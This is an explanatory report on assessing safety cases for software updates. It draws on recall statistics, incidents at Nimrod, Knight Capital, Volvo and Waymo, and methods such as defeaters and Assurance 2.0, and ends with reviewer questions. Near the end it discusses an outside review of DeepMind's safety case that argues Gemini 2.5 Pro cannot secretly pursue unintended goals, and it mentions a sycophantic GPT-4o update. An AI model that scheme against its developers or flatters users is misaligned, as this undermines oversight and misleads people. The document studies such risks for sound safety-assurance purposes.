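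### What the recall figures mean

The 79% is the share of software recalls that came from changes, not the chance that an update fails. Calculating that chance would require a count of all updates, including the harmless ones, which never appear in a recall database. If manufacturers released 10,000 updates in that period, about 2% of them led to a recall, but the figure falls to about 0.2% if they released 100,000.

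The figure doesn't show that updates are riskier than first versions either. Changes led to 192 software recalls and other causes led to the remaining 50, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. If manufacturers released more than about four updates for every new product, the average update was less likely to lead to a recall than the average first version.

Recalls also miss some harmful updates, because somebody has to notice the harm and connect it with the device. Even if version B of the stroke program missed 50% more strokes than version A, doctors at one hospital might see only a few more late diagnoses each month and never suspect the software.

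Newer counts use different categories, so it is hard to tell whether the share has changed. Alemzadeh (2013) classed 153 of 701 device recalls in 2006 as computer-related (22%), and 319 of 1,190 in 2011 (27%). This category covers faulty hardware and batteries as well as software, so these figures can't be compared with FDA's 7.7%. *FDA Medical Device Recalls Decoded*, from the trade site MedDeviceGuide, attributes 5.9% of recalls to software design, based on the site's own count of 58,374 recalls from 2002 to June 2026. For AI devices that reached the market through a 510(k), faults in device design or software design account for about half of recalls.

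None of these figures separates faults in the first version from faults that came with an update. A consultancy's count in MD+DI's *What's Behind Medtech's Recall Epidemic* comes closer to doing so. Recalls that the consultancy attributed to software change control rose by 214% between 2010 and 2015, compared with 96% for software design. But a small number can triple with only a few more recalls, and manufacturers were also putting software into more devices.

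A reviewer can't use any of this to estimate the chance that version B is harmful. But FDA's figure is a reason to think that software needs considerable attention after it reaches the market.

### Cases from aircraft, cars and finance

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots, injuring several passengers. A month later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on, and that about 6,000 aircraft might need a repair. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to make the repair before further passenger flights. For most aircraft, the repair was to return to an earlier version of the software in a flight-control computer.

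That remedy suggests that the newer version handled corrupted data less well. However, the agency called a malfunction of the computer only a possible contributing factor, and did not say that an update had caused the event. If the newer version was more vulnerable, the false premise was that the tests would reveal an increase in harm. Tests with uncorrupted data could not have revealed this increase.

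The same premise failed more clearly in a Volvo recall of June 2025, which covered 11,469 hybrid and electric cars in the United States that could lose their brakes. According to the US road-safety regulator, this could happen after a driver coasted downhill for at least 100 seconds in a mode that slows the car by recharging its battery. A tester who drove on flat roads, or touched the brake pedal every minute, would not have found the fault. The tests needed to cover how long an action lasted as well as the action itself.

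In October 2025, some owners of Jeep's Wrangler 4xe hybrid reported losing power on the road after an over-the-air update. The manufacturer, Stellantis, stopped distributing the update and later recalled vehicles. A quick check in a parked car would not have revealed a fault that appeared only during a drive. The update also reached many owners before the first reports, so even a well-tested update needs to be released slowly enough for someone to stop it.

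In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo changed its software in November to fix the fault and filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December. Austin's school district reported further violations after the November change, and US accident investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026. The further violations show that the evidence for the repair didn't cover every situation in which the original fault occurred, though they don't show that the change made the taxis more dangerous.

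An update can also pass its tests and then fail during installation. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues cite this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) as an example of severe harm from a single faulty deployment. A technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers, and the new instructions activated an abandoned function still on the eighth. The record of the change was wrong for that server, and testing the new code alone would not have revealed the error.

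All of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how common such failures are.

### An argument that assumed its conclusion

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry's report, concluded that leaked or overflowing fuel had reached a very hot air pipe. *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK military's manual on aircraft safety cases, adds that it was at least as likely as not that no part had failed. The valve that probably released the fuel and the pipe that ignited it were both working as designed.

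Past changes to the Nimrod had created the danger. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part. The inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, identifies the hot-air ducts and the modification for air-to-air refuelling as two sources of the fire risk.

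The manufacturer's safety case, finished in 2005, was the best opportunity to find the danger. But everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. They relied on the old version's record, even though the aircraft's design and use had changed during those years. The table compares some statements in the safety case with what the inquiry found.

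| Statement in the safety case | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression equipment protected the area | The area had neither |
| Crews used the hot-air pipe only to start the engines | Crews used it routinely throughout flights |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |

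A reviewer could have checked all four statements without new tests, by inspecting an aircraft, asking its crew and reading the maintenance records. Simple arithmetic would have shown that the last one was wrong. If the estimate applied to a whole aircraft, a leak every fortnight would have required 26 million flying hours a year, or nearly 3,000 aircraft flying day and night.

Nobody did these checks in time on the Nimrod safety case, and independent scrutiny also failed. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, describes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* how the manufacturer handed over the document during a PowerPoint session. No operators or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed. The manufacturer had left 40% of the hazards open, including the one that proved fatal, and over 30% unclassified.

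Haddon-Cave found that auditors of safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. A witness at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash had complained that auditors would "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls this a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe instead of making it safe. The paper also lists missing or neglected procedures for managing change as a sign of a poor safety culture.

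The inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to direct attention to managing risk instead of assuming safety. It also recommended keeping them short and having operators and maintainers help write them. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. *MASSC Issue 3* warns that they can become routine through reuse and overfamiliarity, and that it is a bad sign if all the safety cases in a field start to look the same. A developer who fills in the same template after every update runs this risk.

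### Faulty reasoning in real safety arguments

Nimrod was an extreme case. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three published safety arguments to find out whether faulty reasoning is common. Two were about changes to European air traffic. One change would reduce the vertical distance between aircraft, and the other would replace Europe's separate air traffic organisations with a single one while preserving the existing level of safety. The third argument was about storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay.

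Two reviewers separately read each argument and marked every inference they considered faulty, then agreed on a final list. The overlap below follows from their totals.

| Argument | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Marked by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical distance | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Single air traffic organisation | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

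The reviewers later agreed that one of the three inferences marked in the waste argument was sound. Some of the disagreement over the first argument arose because it repeated one faulty inference many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. But for the single air traffic organisation, reviewer A alone would have missed 4 of the 14 faults found, and reviewer B alone would have missed 6. Reviewer A found 10, reviewer B found 8, and they had 4 in common, so the two-list method used earlier for impact analysis estimates 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 faults in total. The two reviewers together may therefore have missed about 6, though this estimate is rough because the numbers are so small.

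The most common fault in the argument for a smaller vertical distance was evidence that didn't support the claim above it. One claim was that enough direct evidence showed the design of flight crews' training to be valid, but only one of its four supports was about validity. The other three showed only that somebody had specified various parts of the training. A developer would make the same mistake by citing a complete test plan as evidence that version B finds enough strokes.

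The argument for a single organisation treated the whole airspace as safe because each region was safe. It left out the handover of aircraft between controllers in different regions. Greenwell and colleagues call this fallacious composition. A developer who clears the new model, the new threshold and the new scanner separately, without testing them together, reasons the same way.

The full list contains 33 fallacies in eight groups. One is arguing from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence against a claim as proof that the claim is true. "We found no new hazards" is an example, unless the developer describes a search thorough enough to have found any.

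These results come from only three arguments, which Greenwell and colleagues chose from eight because people without specialist knowledge could follow them. The two on air traffic were preliminary. The researchers judged the form of each argument, not the safety of the system, so a faulty argument may still have had a true conclusion.

The list also omits wishful thinking, because it rarely appears explicitly in a safety argument. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" shows how much harm it can do even when it is unstated. A reviewer who checks only the written reasoning may miss it.

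### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and neglect evidence that it isn't. Change-impact arguments seem especially prone to this bias because the developer starts with a finished update, a release date and the conclusion that the update is no worse than the previous version.

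Some supporters of safety cases accept the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections as based on false premises, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

A safety practitioner disagreed with Leveson in a mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*. The practitioner knew companies that had presented the same case for the same equipment both to aviation authorities and under safety-case rules, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors approached it. This is one person's experience. The practitioner did see a bias where IEC 61508 lets developers reuse software as "proven in use" based on its past record, because the requirements for that evidence are weak.

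### Looking for reasons to be wrong

One response to confirmation bias is to require developers and reviewers to write down defeaters, specific doubts that would break a step of the argument if they were true. For the stroke program, they might include these:

- Version B misses more small bleeds than version A, so the claim itself is false.
- The new scoring script counts doubtful cases as correct, so the evidence is unreliable.
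- The test scans include no strokes of one rare kind, so a good result doesn't support a claim about all strokes.

The developer then has to answer each doubt with evidence, change the argument, or state that a risk remains and say who accepted it and why. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies such doubts, known as defeaters, and could give reviewers a starting list. A defeater is useful only if it can affect the decision to release. OpenAI, for example, released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though its testers had expressed unease about it.

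Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, makes defeaters central. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. It also asks how much more likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true than if it were false:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Suppose a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing a test and a harmful one has a 5% chance. The ratio is 16, so a pass turns even odds into odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% confidence that the update is harmless. But if the test contains none of the strokes that the harmful version misses, that version also has an 80% chance of passing. The ratio is then 1, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged. This calculation counters confirmation bias by making the developer estimate how likely a pass would be if the update were harmful.

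Little evidence shows that such methods improve decisions. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a review of ways to calculate confidence, found little to suggest that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Their supporters usually present one example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. Similarly, Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases in general are an effective tool of regulatory oversight.

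Independent challenge has somewhat better support, since Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers each found faults the other missed. But independent scrutiny failed on Nimrod, so appointing an outsider isn't enough. *MASSC Issue 3* calls for a reviewer free from undue commercial, peer and rank pressure.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's published safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind claimed that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months. They followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the model was not safe to use. Three of the gaps they found would make it hard to tell when an update had invalidated the safety case.

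DeepMind did not define the system precisely, so the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also included its surrounding software, long-term memory, tools and safeguards. If an engineer later gave the model a long-term memory, two people could reasonably disagree about whether this changed the system that the safety case covered.

The safety case also left the limits on use unclear. It covered "internal deployment" but did not explain in detail which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. The term could have meant only DeepMind's researchers or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. Moving the model from a research team to the engineers who maintain Android could therefore count as ordinary use or as a major change in conditions.

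DeepMind also did not explain how long the conclusion would remain valid. Its alert thresholds are meant to leave room for progress before the next regular test. But the safety case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, such as awareness of its own situation, and DeepMind was working to add some of them because they make an AI product more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state in the safety case what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

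The developer of the stroke program could write down such limits before release. The argument for version B might lapse after one year, or sooner if the program flags more than 12% of scans in any week or the hospital buys a new kind of scanner. A reviewer can check these conditions without understanding the model.

The review has limits. It was unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on a release or wrote it as research, and the reviewers applied the stricter standard for release decisions. They had little contact with the company, which may hold documents that address some of their criticisms. Bloomfield helped develop the method they used, and they did not compare it with another, so other methods might have found the same gaps. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and for stating its structure unusually clearly.

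The review took about four person-months, but some model releases, such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, are less than three months apart. For frequent updates, an outside reviewer might examine the definition, limits and expiry conditions in depth once, then check each update against them.

### Questions for the reviewer

A reviewer with little time can start with the questions that need no new tests, because those questions would have exposed most of the errors in the Nimrod safety case. To avoid adopting the developer's view, the reviewer should write down an expected answer before reading the developer's, as Barrett and colleagues recommend for judging risks.

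| Question | Failure that shows why it matters |
|---|---|
| Do the people who use and maintain the system recognise the description of it? | The Nimrod safety case relied on fire equipment that didn't exist |
| Is the tested version running everywhere, with no old parts left behind? | One of Knight Capital's eight servers still had the old code |
| Did the old version earn its record under today's conditions? | Modifications had changed the Nimrod during its 30 years of flying |
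| Would the tests have gone badly if the update were harmful? | Volvo's brakes could fail only after 100 seconds of coasting |
| Does the evidence for a repair cover every situation in which the fault occurred? | Waymo's taxis passed more school buses after a software change |
| Does each piece of evidence support the exact claim above it? | A specification for flight crews' training was offered as evidence that its design was valid |
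| Has anyone tested the changed parts together? | An argument about European airspace ignored handovers between regions |
| Which doubts are still open, and who accepted them? | The manufacturer left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards open |
| How many people will have the update before the developer can stop it? | Jeep's update reached many drivers before Stellantis withdrew it |
| What would make this argument expire? | Google DeepMind had not stated what behaviour would invalidate its safety case |
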